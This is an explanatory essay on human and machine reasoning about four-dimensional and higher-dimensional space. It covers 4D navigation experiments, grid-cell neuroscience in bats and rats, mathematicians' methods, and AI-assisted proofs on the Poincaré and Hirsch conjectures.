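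*Four-Dimensional Representation in Human Cognition and Difficulties with Demonstrations* (Frank, 2014), a commentary on Wang's work, started a dispute about whether people need a 4D representation to estimate hypervolume. Wang replied in the same journal that her evidence was stronger than earlier evidence.

The matter is hard to settle because people may estimate hypervolume well without reasoning in four dimensions. An object's hypervolume equals the average volume of its slices multiplied by its extent along the fourth axis, so someone who gives a higher number whenever the visible solids look large will tend to be right. A good hypervolume test therefore needs objects for which this habit fails, such as ones with large slices but a small extent along the fourth axis.

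### The colour-cube test

Miwa, Sakai and Hashimoto (2018) let people handle a hypercube instead of just watching it. They projected it into a 3D scene and gave each of its eight cubical sides a different colour. Igarashi and Sawada (2023), in *4D Exploring System for Intuitive Understanding of 4D Space*, explain that users turned the hypercube by grabbing and moving one of the scene's vanishing points, where parallel edges appear to meet.

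Ogmen and colleagues report that twelve people had up to three hours to explore before a test in which they had to travel between checkpoints in the 4D space. One person dropped out, three did poorly, and eight got at least 70% of the checkpoints right. In a second experiment, twelve people saw four views of a coloured hypercube and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Two dropped out, three did poorly, and seven scored at least 70%.

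Solvers can answer the colour question by elimination instead of mentally rotating the hypercube. You can't see two opposite sides of a solid cube at once from outside, so if green appears with red in one view and with blue in another, neither red nor blue is opposite green. Each side of a hypercube touches six of the other seven, so anyone who has seen green with six other colours knows that the remaining one is opposite. A solver who works this way understands something true about hypercubes but may have no mental image of one.

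### Why "3 1/2 D"?

When you see a chair from a new angle, its image on your retina changes shape, yet you see a rigid chair that has turned. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to test whether people can also see that a hypercube is rigid when it turns in 4D, although its 3D shadow stretches and shrinks.

Participants wearing a virtual-reality headset saw two wireframe objects, one above the other. Both were cubes in some trials and 3D shadows of hypercubes in others. One object only rotated, while the other also changed shape. Participants had three seconds to choose the rigid one, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

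The six participants were all students, and one was an author of the paper. The researchers excluded one participant who scored 54.9%. In the first experiment, the headset sat on a rack on the table, and the viewpoint was fixed. When the distortion ran from side to side, the other five participants scored 98.8% with cubes and 97.6% with hypercubes. When it ran in and out, they scored 67.1% with cubes and 52.5% with hypercubes. When it ran up and down, they scored 61.8% with cubes and 71.8% with hypercubes.

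In the second experiment, the same five people wore the headset and could change their viewpoint by moving their heads. For the two harder kinds of distortion, their scores rose to about 97% with cubes and to 89% and 92% with hypercubes. They took roughly 0.6 seconds to answer correctly about a hypercube, slightly longer than for a cube.

He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between cubes and hypercubes in either experiment. But with five people, this is weak evidence that there was no difference. In the second experiment, accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points higher for cubes, which was just short of significance.

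They call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because their participants could extract and use 4D information but showed no evidence of a full 4D experience. A viewer might see a solid shape whose parts move in a strangely orderly way, and judge correctly that the movement is rigid, without seeing a hypercube.

Even the claim about 4D information is open to doubt. The non-rigid object had random deformations on top of its rotation, so a participant could often have succeeded by choosing whichever shadow wobbled less. He et al. argue that participants did not use 3D cues, because distorting the shapes beforehand made no difference. But this is mainly evidence against the use of shape cues, and wobble is a motion cue.

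The experiment also provides little evidence about learning, because accuracy did not reliably improve from one session to the next after an initial training session. He and colleagues suggest that the participants may have used visual mechanisms they already had. If so, part of the skill needed no new faculty, and the players in the maze experiment, who began near chance, were learning something quite different.

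### Mental rotation

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of shapes made of cubes and asked whether the two were the same shape or mirror images. People took longer when the angle between the shapes was larger, as if they were turning one shape in their minds until it matched the other.

*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, extends the task to shapes made of hypercubes. In its pilot experiment, people compared flat pictures of these shapes seen from different viewpoints. With new shapes and no feedback, they did little better than chance. Feedback raised their scores reliably above chance. When the same shape appeared throughout, their scores were close to perfect even without feedback.

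The success with one familiar shape is probably the least informative of these results, because people can learn what pictures of it look like without learning its geometry, just as someone can recognize a building from photographs without being able to draw its floor plan. New shapes test transfer, one of the marks of a native representation, and people needed feedback to improve on those. Feedback can teach people the geometry, but also which details of the pictures tend to go with the right answer.

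Work on ordinary 3D rotation complicates this contrast between real rotation and tricks. For *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) recruited nineteen people to do a virtual-reality version of the original task, and excluded four for atypical behaviour. In some trials, participants could turn one shape with a thumbstick, but it vanished while turning. They averaged only 1.05 turns per trial and often stopped with the shapes as much as 45 degrees out of line, yet they answered accurately.

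Khazoum and colleagues infer that people compare rough symbolic descriptions, such as "up, up, back, left", and make large jumps from one viewpoint to another. If people do this with familiar solids, then describing a 4D shape in words, with two extra directions, could be part of normal human spatial reasoning rather than cheating. Success at mental rotation, in three dimensions or four, also wouldn't by itself show that somebody is turning a picture in the mind.

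### Skill without the experience

People who wear glasses that turn the world upside down are clumsy at first. With practice, some have managed to ride a bicycle through city streets, though the world generally still looked upside down to them. Ogmen and colleagues use this to separate what people can do from what they experience. A player who points accurately through a 4D maze could likewise have adapted their movements without any change in their perception.

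There is little evidence of 4D experience beyond people's own reports, including those of some mathematicians. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, a short article in the journal *Perception*, reports that when people look at the flat outline of a hypercube, it keeps flipping between different solid shapes, up to 28 of them, much as a line drawing of a cube flips between two. The article treats these shapes as local 3D views of the hypercube and therefore as a direct insight into the fourth dimension. But the viewer sees a 3D solid each time, so one could equally conclude that human vision keeps interpreting a drawing of a 4D object as 3D.

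Confidence ratings don't settle the matter either. Participants in the rigidity experiment were more confident when they were right, which He and colleagues took as a sign that they were aware of what they saw. But the participants could have been aware of a difference between two moving solids without being aware of a fourth dimension.

The small samples matter more for some claims than for others. One person who clearly reasons in 4D would be enough to show that a human brain can do it, and Aflalo and Graziano collected enough data to analyse each player separately. But five players are too few to show how common the ability is. And even a large sample couldn't show that players see in 4D if they could get the same answers by following a rule.

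Better tasks could narrow this down. The cruder rule would fail in a maze with several bends along the same axis and forced rotations between them. Experimenters could also ask players to do mental arithmetic as they move through the maze. This should badly disrupt players who are keeping track of four numbers, but have much less effect on players who simply see where the start is.

The evidence so far supports the view that some people can learn a 4D skill in an hour or two, though others don't learn it in several. It doesn't support the view that they develop a native representation of 4D space, because the quick judgments of rigidity may depend on 3D cues and the accurate pointing may depend on slow reasoning. All of this evidence comes from people who first encountered 4D space as adults and practiced only briefly. Ogmen and colleagues raise the possibility that humans can build higher-dimensional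 spaces only early in childhood, in which case practice in adulthood would come too late.

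## Is the brain's map of space built for two dimensions, three, or any number?

The brain cells that track an animal's position fire in their most regular patterns on flat surfaces. Some also track position in three dimensions, and in theory these cells could represent more than a dozen dimensions. Their flexibility matters for 4D learning because practice can only use mechanisms the brain already has or can develop.

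### Cells for place, direction and distance

A place cell in the hippocampus is active when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's firing field. Different place cells have different fields, so the active ones indicate where the animal is. A head-direction cell is active when the animal faces a certain way, wherever it is. Palgi (2025) recorded head-direction cells in bats flying outdoors on a remote oceanic island and found that they worked as a stable compass.

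Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each has many firing fields, which on a flat floor form a lattice of equilateral triangles, like the centres of hexagonal tiles. Grid cells keep tracking position in complete darkness, according to *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, a 2026 review, so they are good candidates for carrying out path integration.

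*Hexagons all the way down* describes how grid cells come in groups, which neuroscientists call grid modules. The cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another. "Module" has a narrower meaning here than "a specialized part of a mind", since all the grid modules together would make up one such part.

A single grid cell is active in many places, so an animal can't work out where it is from that cell alone, but it can by combining several modules with different spacings. Suppose a corridor has twelve places, numbered 0 to 11. One module has three cells, each active at every third place, and another has four cells, each active at every fourth. The rows below show which cell in each module is active at each place.

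```
place        0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
spacing 3    0  1  2  0  1  2  0  1  2  0  1  2
spacing 4    0  1  2  3  0  1  2  3  0  1  2  3
```

At place 7, cell 1 is active in the first module and cell 3 in the second, and no other place in the corridor has this pair. The pairs start to repeat at place 12. If we add modules with spacings of 5 and 7, the corridor can have 3 × 4 × 5 × 7 = 420 places before a combination repeats. The four modules have only 19 cells in total, while an animal with one cell per place would need 420.

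This code also makes path integration easy. When the animal steps right, each module moves to its next cell, wherever the animal is in the corridor. But small errors can have large effects. If the second module slips forward by one cell at place 7, the pair becomes 1 and 0, which means place 4.

### Flying bats and climbing rats

Place cells can cover three dimensions. In 2013, researchers reported recordings from fruit bats flying around a room. Of 73 cells active during flight, 55 were place cells. Their firing fields were about a metre across and filled the room fairly evenly. Of 82 fields, 75 were statistically indistinguishable from spheres, so these cells represented height about as precisely as horizontal position.

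Many theorists expected grid cells to do something similar, with their firing fields arranged like stacked oranges. Two regular ways of stacking equal balls pack them as tightly as possible, and in both, each ball touches twelve others. *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex* (Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for these arrangements in four flying bats. The researchers found 66 cells with at least ten firing fields and compared each cell's fields with about three million possible lattices. Three cells fitted one type of stacking and none fitted the other, no more than chance would produce.

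In 14 or 20 of the 66 cells, depending on the statistical test, neighbouring fields were a fairly constant distance apart, so they weren't scattered at random. Ginosar and colleagues called this local order. The distances are regular but the angles are not, so no pattern repeats across the room. Earlier recordings from bats crawling on a surface had shown ordinary triangular lattices.

The pattern was even less regular in rats. Grieves, Jedidi-Ayoub and colleagues (2021), in *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats*, let seven rats explore a climbing frame of about one cubic metre, and analysed 47 cells that had stable lattices on a flat floor. In the frame, the same cells had larger fields, in positions that seemed random and lacked even the constant distances seen in bats. The cells averaged 2.9 fields each, about the same as on the floor, even though they had an extra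 dimension to cover. The fields stayed in the same places throughout a session, so they could still help to identify a location.

Grieves and colleagues suspect that the difference between the species comes from how they move. A bat can fly in any direction, but the rats had to follow the bars and preferred to move horizontally. Computer models make this plausible. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, a neural network trained in a 3D space developed locally ordered fields like those of bats, and the arrangement of the fields depended on the paths it had taken.

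Ginosar and colleagues also showed that one rule could produce both the flat lattice and the looser 3D arrangement. They treated firing fields as particles that repel each other when close and attract each other when further apart. In a simulated room only 10 centimetres high, the particles often settled into nearly perfect hexagons, but in a full-sized room they showed only local order. So the brain may not contain a blueprint for a flat lattice, and the lattice could just be what this kind of process produces on a floor.

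### Is height special?

In 2013, Jeffery, Jovalekic and colleagues proposed in *Navigating in a three-dimensional world* that the brain uses a "bicoded" map. No one had yet published recordings of grid cells in a 3D volume. They suggested that brains measure distance in the plane an animal moves in and register the direction at right angles to it more crudely. Similarly, on a hiking map, you can measure horizontal distances with a ruler, but height appears only as shading. A walker can see that one place is higher than another, but can't calculate the straight-line distance between them without a key to the shading. On this view, a rat that ran along the ground and then up a tree would switch from one flat map to another.

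Much of their evidence came from rats on a spiral track. Place cells and grid cells that were active at one point on a coil tended to be active at the same point on the coils above and below, as if height hardly mattered. Another clue came from astronauts, who tend to treat some surface as the floor even in weightlessness, and sometimes have the sudden illusion that the floor and another surface have changed places.

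Jeffery and colleagues thought that a full 3D map had probably never evolved in any species, because it would demand too much of the brain. It would need three numbers for position and three for direction, and the result of successive rotations in three dimensions depends on their order. They cited the 4D maze experiment as support, since it suggested that people can navigate quite well with a lower-dimensional representation and some rules of thumb.

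In a reply printed alongside the paper, Stella and colleagues described simulating grid cells in a flying animal and finding that a regular 3D lattice formed by itself, without extra resources. They concluded that rats lack such lattices only because they never learned to fly. The bats recorded later could fly but had no such lattice, which is stronger evidence against the simulation than against the idea that experience matters.

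Wang and Street objected that a separate code for height can still be part of a 3D representation, by their generous standard. They added that they knew of no inherent obstacle to representing four dimensions with neurons. In another reply, Yamahachi, Moser and Moser pointed out that grid patterns also break into pieces in a flat zigzag maze, restarting in each corridor. A patchwork of maps is therefore not evidence that the brain treats height differently from the horizontal dimensions.

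Later recordings give the bicoded map mixed support. The nearly spherical place fields in bats are hard to reconcile with a crude code for height. Ginosar and colleagues also found that, of 125 cells in the bats' entorhinal cortex, 18 responded to the upward or downward tilt of the head and 51 to horizontal direction.

But the newest work on grid cells revives part of the proposal. *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* (Qi and Yartsev, 2026) found that individual flights lie roughly in a plane, both in the laboratory and in the wild, and that a hexagonal lattice on that plane described grid-cell activity well. If the plane changes from flight to flight, pooling many flights could make a regular flat pattern look irregular in 3D, which might explain some of the earlier findings.

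They also found signs that the cells of a module still worked as a two-dimensional system. In the corridor example, the cells of each module form a ring, because the first cell follows the last. Cells whose pattern repeats in two directions form the surface of a doughnut instead, and the joint activity of the bats' grid cells was consistent with that shape. A bat may therefore fly through three dimensions by applying a two-dimensional code to one plane at a time.

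### Walking home on a small planet

People also seem to rely on flat maps when their surroundings are not flat. If you walk 100 metres from the north pole of a tiny planet to its equator, turn right and walk another 100 metres along the equator, you can get back to where you started by turning right 90 degrees and walking 100 metres. After the same walk on flat ground, you would have to turn right 135 degrees and walk 141 metres.

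Kim and Doeller (2024), in *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment*, had 20 adults walk such routes in virtual reality, on a sphere and on a plane. On the sphere, they turned and walked roughly as if the ground were flat. Flat geometry accounted for 67% of the variation in a typical participant's turns, and spherical geometry for 50%. Nine participants knew some spherical geometry, such as that the angles of a triangle on a sphere don't add up to 180 degrees, but their bias toward flat geometry was just as strong.

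The same participants also had to find hidden animals whose locations they had learned. Someone with a full 3D map could imagine a straight line through the sphere to the target and follow it along the surface, however far away the target was. Someone who pieces together flat local maps should have more trouble with distant targets. Participants' first choice of direction was 38.5 degrees less accurate for far targets than for near ones on the sphere, but only 2.5 degrees less accurate on the plane.

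They still ended up much closer to the far targets than chance would predict. In a simulation, Kim and Doeller covered the sphere with flat triangles and planned routes across them. When the triangles were joined in the best order, the errors stayed below 20 degrees. So a patchwork of flat maps works fairly well, and an animal may gain little from anything more elaborate. However, the participants were walking on a flat treadmill, so their bodily cues suggested that the ground was flat.

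Widdowson and Wang (2021), in *Human navigation in curved spaces*, went further and curved the 3D space itself, including the paths of light. If such a space were spherical and empty, you would see the back of your own head. Participants travelled along two straight legs and then pointed to where they had started. In one experiment, twelve people first had five minutes to explore the spherical space. Their average answer was within 3 degrees of the correct answer for flat space, and 27 degrees from the correct answer for the spherical space. Their answers were much the same in the second half of the session, after more than half an hour in the space.

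This looks discouraging for anyone hoping to develop a feeling for strange geometries, but the 4D maze players had practiced longer and received regular feedback. Their task also required a less radical change. Keeping track of a journey in four dimensions takes one more number, but Pythagoras' theorem still holds, whereas it fails in a curved space. Widdowson and Wang thought that people would need much more elaborate training, perhaps with diagrams, and left open whether it would work. They had trouble understanding what they saw in the curved spaces themselves until they drew diagrams.

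### Many dimensions from flat modules

A brain could represent many dimensions without any high-dimensional lattices. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* (Klukas, Lewis and Fiete, 2020) begins with the difficulty of building such lattices. To distinguish ten positions along each dimension, a single group of cells would need about 100 cells in two dimensions, 10,000 in four and 10 billion in ten. Its wiring would also work only for a fixed number of dimensions.

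Klukas and colleagues instead propose that every module stays two-dimensional but encodes a different projection, or "shadow", of the animal's position. A fly's shadow on a wall shows its position along two directions but not the third. A second shadow, cast from another angle, supplies the third. With *M* modules, the code can handle up to 2*M* dimensions. They estimate that a brain has four to eight modules, which would allow 8 to 16 dimensions.

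The two small modules from the corridor show what the mixing achieves. Suppose the animal is on a floor of square tiles, and the module with spacing 3 counts steps east while the module with spacing 4 counts steps north. Together they can distinguish the 12 tiles of a 3-by-4 block. But if the animal only walks east, they can distinguish just three places, because the module counting steps north never changes.

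Now suppose the first module tracks east *plus* north and the second tracks east *minus* north. An animal that walks only east or only north can again distinguish 12 places. One that walks in both directions can distinguish the ten tiles of a 2-by-5 block. The same cells can therefore cover a long range in one dimension or a short range in two without rewiring.

Evidence suggests that grid cells handle more than physical space. Klukas and colleagues list studies that found grid-like activity for the direction of gaze, the focus of attention and pictures of cartoon birds that varied in two features. Kim and Doeller add smells and social information. Much of the human evidence comes from brain scans, which show the combined activity of large numbers of cells, but recordings in rodents indicate that individual cells can serve both spatial and non-spatial tasks. These findings support the idea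 that the brain reuses a 2D code, but they don't show that the code extends to higher dimensions, because, as Kim and Doeller point out, the experiments used only two-dimensional material.

3D recordings can test the theory. If each module receives a different shadow, its cells' firing fields should be stretched along the direction that its shadow leaves out, and this direction should differ between modules. The bats' fields were roughly spherical. Klukas and colleagues suggest that cells like these may combine the output of several modules. Qi and Yartsev's finding is a further difficulty for the theory, because if all the modules use the plane of the current flight, they receive the same shadow. Bats may not need the more general code when they fly, but so far no one has observed a brain using it.

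### What training could change

Experience affects these cells, though perhaps not their basic design. Kim and Doeller describe an experiment in which rats grew up in opaque spherical cages. The rats had no normal grid patterns when they first entered a flat arena, but developed them within a few days. This suggests that the code for flat space is largely prepared in advance and needs only a little ordinary experience to mature.

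Adult animals can adapt as well. Jeffery and colleagues describe three rats that ran on a track aboard the space shuttle in 1998. The track bent through three dimensions, so three right-angle turns brought the rats back to the start. Two of the rats' place cells behaved abnormally in the first session but had stable, normal-looking fields five days later. The rats may have learned to keep track of turns in 3D, or they may have used visual landmarks to make a separate flat map of each stretch.

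If the theory of mixed shadows is right, 4D learning wouldn't require new kinds of cells or new wiring within the modules. The learner would only have to change the input to each module, which seems more realistic in a few hours of practice. But the 4D experiments measured pointing, judgments and reaction times, not brain activity, so they can't show whether successful players used their grid cells this way or kept track of four numbers in working memory. Recordings from several grid modules during a 4D maze could help distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts that the modules' patterns will become distorted in different ways.

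The evolved structure would still set a limit. With eight modules, the code can represent at most 16 dimensions, and the range it can cover in each dimension shrinks well before that. No amount of practice would let these cells represent a hundred-dimensional space all at once. A machine built on the same plan could have fifty modules or more. Mixing the inputs would give it a suitable form of representation, but it would need the capacity of those extra modules to use that form in a hundred dimensions.

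## How do mathematicians and AI systems reason about spaces nobody can picture?

Mathematicians prove facts about spaces of four, nine or a thousand dimensions without being able to picture them whole. They rely on algebra and a collection of partial pictures, switching between them when one stops working. AI systems have recently settled famous questions about such spaces too, but their proofs so far look more like excellent algebra than the result of a new ability to picture these spaces.

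### Where three-dimensional intuition fails

A square with sides 4 units long has room for four circles of radius 1, one in each corner. Each circle touches its neighbours, and a circle of radius 0.41 just fits in the gap in the middle. A cube of side 4 has room for eight balls of radius 1, one in each corner, and the ball that just fits between them has a radius of 0.73. The same construction works in a box with any number of dimensions.

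The centre of a corner ball is 1 unit from the middle of the box along every axis, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between them in *n* dimensions is √*n*. The corner ball takes up the last unit of that distance, so the middle ball has a radius of √*n* − 1. The faces of the box are always 2 units from the middle. In nine dimensions the middle ball has a radius of √9 − 1 = 2, so it touches the faces, and in ten it pokes out through them. From 1,206 dimensions upwards, it has a larger volume than the box.

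The corner balls block the middle ball in the direction of the corners, but it has plenty of room to bulge out at the middle of a face, which is as far from the nearest corner balls as the middle of the box is. The bulge seems absurd if you imagine the corner balls hemming in the middle one.

Volumes are also surprising. The smallest box that can hold a ball of radius 1 has sides of length 2, and the last column of the table gives the share of that box the ball fills.

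| Dimensions | Radius of the middle ball | Volume of a ball of radius 1 | Share of its own box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 3.14 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 4.19 | 52% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.93 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 5.26 | 16% |
| 9 | 2.00 | 3.30 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 3.47 | 0.026 | 1 in 40 million |

The volume of a ball with a radius of one unit peaks in five dimensions and then shrinks towards zero. Going from *n* − 2 dimensions to *n* multiplies the volume by 2π/*n*, which is less than 1 once *n* is 7 or more. The peak means little because its position depends on the unit of length. A ball with a radius of half a unit, for example, has its largest volume in one dimension. The share of the smallest enclosing box that the ball fills is the same in any unit, and it falls with each added dimension.

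### What mathematicians do instead

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the mind has several powerful faculties that work together loosely, including language, spatial sense, logic, and an intuitive sense of similarity and of processes. A mathematician who can't use one of them on a problem can often use another.

People's intuition for processes helps them reason about an extra dimension. Thurston noted that time is mathematically no different from one more dimension of space, but that people think about it quite differently. Topologists, who study the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, usually think of a deformation as something that happens over time, although they could treat all its stages together as one fixed shape with an extra dimension. The people who watched slices of 4D objects in Wang's experiments may have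 used the same ability.

Algebra can make a shape simple even when nobody can picture it. Each corner of a 20-dimensional cube is a string of 20 zeros and ones, and moving along an edge changes one digit. The cube has 1,048,576 corners, but you never need more than 20 steps to get from one to another, because there are only 20 digits to change. The digits are easier to use than a picture here, unlike in Simon's number game, where the picture was easier for a human player.

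Symmetry saves work in the same way. The nine-dimensional box has 512 corner balls, but they are all alike, so a calculation about one applies to the rest.

Probability helps explain why a ball fills so little of its box. If you choose a point in the box at random, each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and its square is 1/3 on average. With 20 coordinates, the squares add up to about 6.7, so the point is typically about 2.6 units from the middle. The ball extends only 1 unit from the middle, so nearly all of these points lie outside it. Someone who reasons this way can find the last row of the table unsurprising without picturing anything in 20 dimensions.

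Analogy with two and three dimensions is probably the most natural method, but it can mislead. In 1933 Karol Borsuk asked whether every shape of limited size in *n* dimensions can be cut into *n* + 1 pieces, each smaller across than the original. This is always possible in two and three dimensions. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed in 1993 that some shapes cannot be cut this way in some very high dimensions, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result by an OpenAI model that such shapes exist in as few as nine dimensions.

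Mathematicians therefore need to know which features of a partial picture to trust. Harriss and Stange (2026), in *Mathematical Illustration*, describe a distinction that the philosopher Kenneth Manders drew for Euclid's diagrams. Euclid's first proposition uses two overlapping circles to build a triangle with equal sides. The circles still cross in a slightly inaccurate drawing, so a reader can take that fact from the picture, but the sides may not be exactly equal, so their equality needs an argument. Computer images can also mislead. Early pictures of the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, seemed to contain separate specks, but Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the set is in one piece.

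Thurston also stressed that people understand the same idea in several ways. The derivative, for example, is the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, a rule for manipulating symbols and what you see when you look at the curve under a stronger and stronger microscope. He remembered taking time to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others. People looking at a room don't have to do this, because they see its parts already connected.

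Mathematicians differ in how much they use images. Jacques Hadamard questioned his colleagues about their thinking for a book published in 1945. Harriss and Stange write that he found it was often visual or based on a sense of movement, and that many did not think directly in words or symbols. But *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (2018) quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who said he thought "almost entirely in words and formulae", and Bertrand Russell, who said he thought only in words that he imagined spoken. These reports rely on introspection, so they may be wrong about what the brain was doing. If they are even roughly right, a person can be a first-rate mathematician without vivid mental pictures.

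### Blind geometers and brain scans

In the late 1950s Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can be turned inside out without being torn or creased, if the surface can pass through itself. His proof did not make it easy to see how. Bernard Morin, a French topologist who had been blind since the age of six, worked out one of the first explicit ways to do it and made clay models of the stages. His example shows that someone can do very demanding spatial work without sight, though Morin had seen for six years and could still use his hands. It doesn't show that he could imagine a fourth dimension, because the whole process takes place in three.

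Brain scans give some idea of what mathematicians' thinking has in common. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. Each participant heard a short statement, had four seconds to think and then judged it true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about history and nature. Others came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant."

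The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the non-mathematical ones right. The control group got 64% of the non-mathematical statements right but only 37% of the mathematical ones, and guessing would give 33%.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, a network of areas at the front, top and lower sides of the brain became more active. All four branches of mathematics activated this network, and it barely overlapped with the areas for language and general knowledge. Parts of it also respond to numbers and formulas in people who aren't mathematicians. So even Hardy's "words and formulae" may have depended largely on areas outside the language system.

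These areas overlap with a network that becomes active in many difficult tasks, so they might have been more active only because the mathematics was harder. Amalric and Dehaene checked this by comparing mathematical statements that the mathematicians found easy with non-mathematical ones they found difficult. The easy mathematics still produced more activity in these areas.

Geometry differed from the other branches only in producing slightly more activity in two of the areas. Statements the mathematicians rated as easy to visualize also produced some extra activity. The scans showed no sign of a separate brain region for advanced geometry. However, such scans show where the brain is active but not what form the information takes, and judging a statement in four seconds is very different from spending a year on a proof.

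*On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) describes repeating the task with three blind mathematicians, one blind from birth and two from childhood. They used much the same brain network as sighted mathematicians, but also had activity in the occipital cortex, which handles vision in sighted people. They may have been forming mental images, or the area may have taken on other functions.

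The network appears early in childhood. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* (Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues, 2026) followed children with yearly brain scans from the end of preschool to second grade. At age five to six, the children already used a network like that of adults when they listened to mathematical sentences. One area on the left side of the brain responded more to geometry than to arithmetic. Between the ages of five and eight, several areas became more selective for mathematics.

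Mathematicians therefore seem to do advanced work with brain systems that nearly everyone has. It is less clear how much their training changes those systems. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari, quoted in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, suggested teaching advanced mathematics to people who don't know any and watching how the connections form.

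### A sphere that isn't smooth in the usual way

An ordinary sphere consists of all the points at a fixed distance from a centre in three-dimensional space. The four-dimensional sphere consists of all such points in five-dimensional space. Specifying a position on a small patch of it takes four numbers.

Mathematicians say two spaces have the same topology if they can match the points of one with the points of the other continuously, without tearing. A smooth match is stricter because it must be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. This function pairs each *x* with exactly one *y*, and the cube root reverses it continuously. But the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the cube root isn't smooth there.

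That match is bad, but you can also match a line smoothly with itself by pairing every number with itself. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also has a smooth match with it. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but have no smooth match with it.

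Nobody could check every possible match, so the proof uses invariants, which are properties that any match would preserve. A doughnut has one hole and a ball has none, so no continuous match between them exists. An exotic sphere has the same topology as the normal one, so distinguishing them requires a much subtler invariant. Yudkowsky wanted a codic cortex to pick out invariants at a glance, but this subtler invariant takes many pages to calculate.

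The OpenAI papers give two proofs that an exotic sphere exists. The first uses an invariant derived from Khovanov homology, which assigns algebraic objects to knots and links. Kim Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognized in this proof a programme that Morrison and two colleagues had developed, with tools called "lasagna modules". These involve surfaces in a four-dimensional space from which small balls have been removed. Each ball's boundary is three-dimensional, and a surface meets it in closed loops, which people can draw as ordinary knots and links. The second proof counts solutions to equations for "monopoles". Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the second proof.

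Much of the first proof's geometric insight may therefore have come from people, who had already found a way to turn a question about four dimensions into algebra about loops in three dimensions. The model then completed their programme.

### A very long walk

The second problem is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The problem is to find the most edges you could need to walk along to get from one corner of a polytope to another by the shortest route. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that this number is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. An ordinary cube fits, since it has 6 sides and 3 dimensions and you need at most 3 edges. The 20-dimensional cube fits too, since it has 40 sides and you need at most 20 edges.

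Francisco Santos found the first exception in 2010. Like the 20-dimensional cube, a later one has 20 dimensions and 40 sides, but it needs 21 steps. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then moved to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It allowed longer walks, provided their length never exceeded some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions, such as the square of their sum. Experts disagreed about whether it was true, and most wouldn't have bet either way.

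The question matters for the simplex method, which companies use for tasks such as planning deliveries. The textbook form of the method finds the best plan by moving from corner to corner of a polytope, so it can't always be fast if even the shortest walk can be enormous. Huiberts adds that real programs use many tricks the textbook form leaves out, so the practical effect is small.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the conjecture. An OpenAI model disproved it on November 24, 2026, and Lean has checked the proof. Huiberts, citing an AI she asked, reports that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, which is a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros.

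No physical system could hold a separate coordinate for each of those dimensions, so the model can't have found this polytope by perceiving it. It could still have had an intuition for smaller parts and for ways of combining them. Mathematicians also build from smaller parts, and Huiberts notes that they used simple products to turn Santos's one exception into an infinite family. A built-in ability to picture 20 dimensions might help someone find a good part, but they would have to reason their way to the rest.

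### Geometric intuition or algebra?

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time its model used to find these results, what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

An earlier result on the unit distance problem gives a better clue. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of dots on a flat sheet can be exactly 1 unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a well-chosen grid. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI refuted this with a straightforward query to a chatbot. Anyone can picture dots on a sheet, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the solution came from algebraic number theory. The model used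 systems of complex numbers whose symmetries translate into dense patterns of dots. Number theorists had known these tools for decades, but the mathematicians involved had thought it far-fetched to use them on this problem.

Wide knowledge and a willingness to try unlikely combinations explain this success at least as well as a sharper picture of the plane would. Both are closer to greater capacity than to a new form of representation. Scale can matter too. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for a recent result on the equations of fluid flow.

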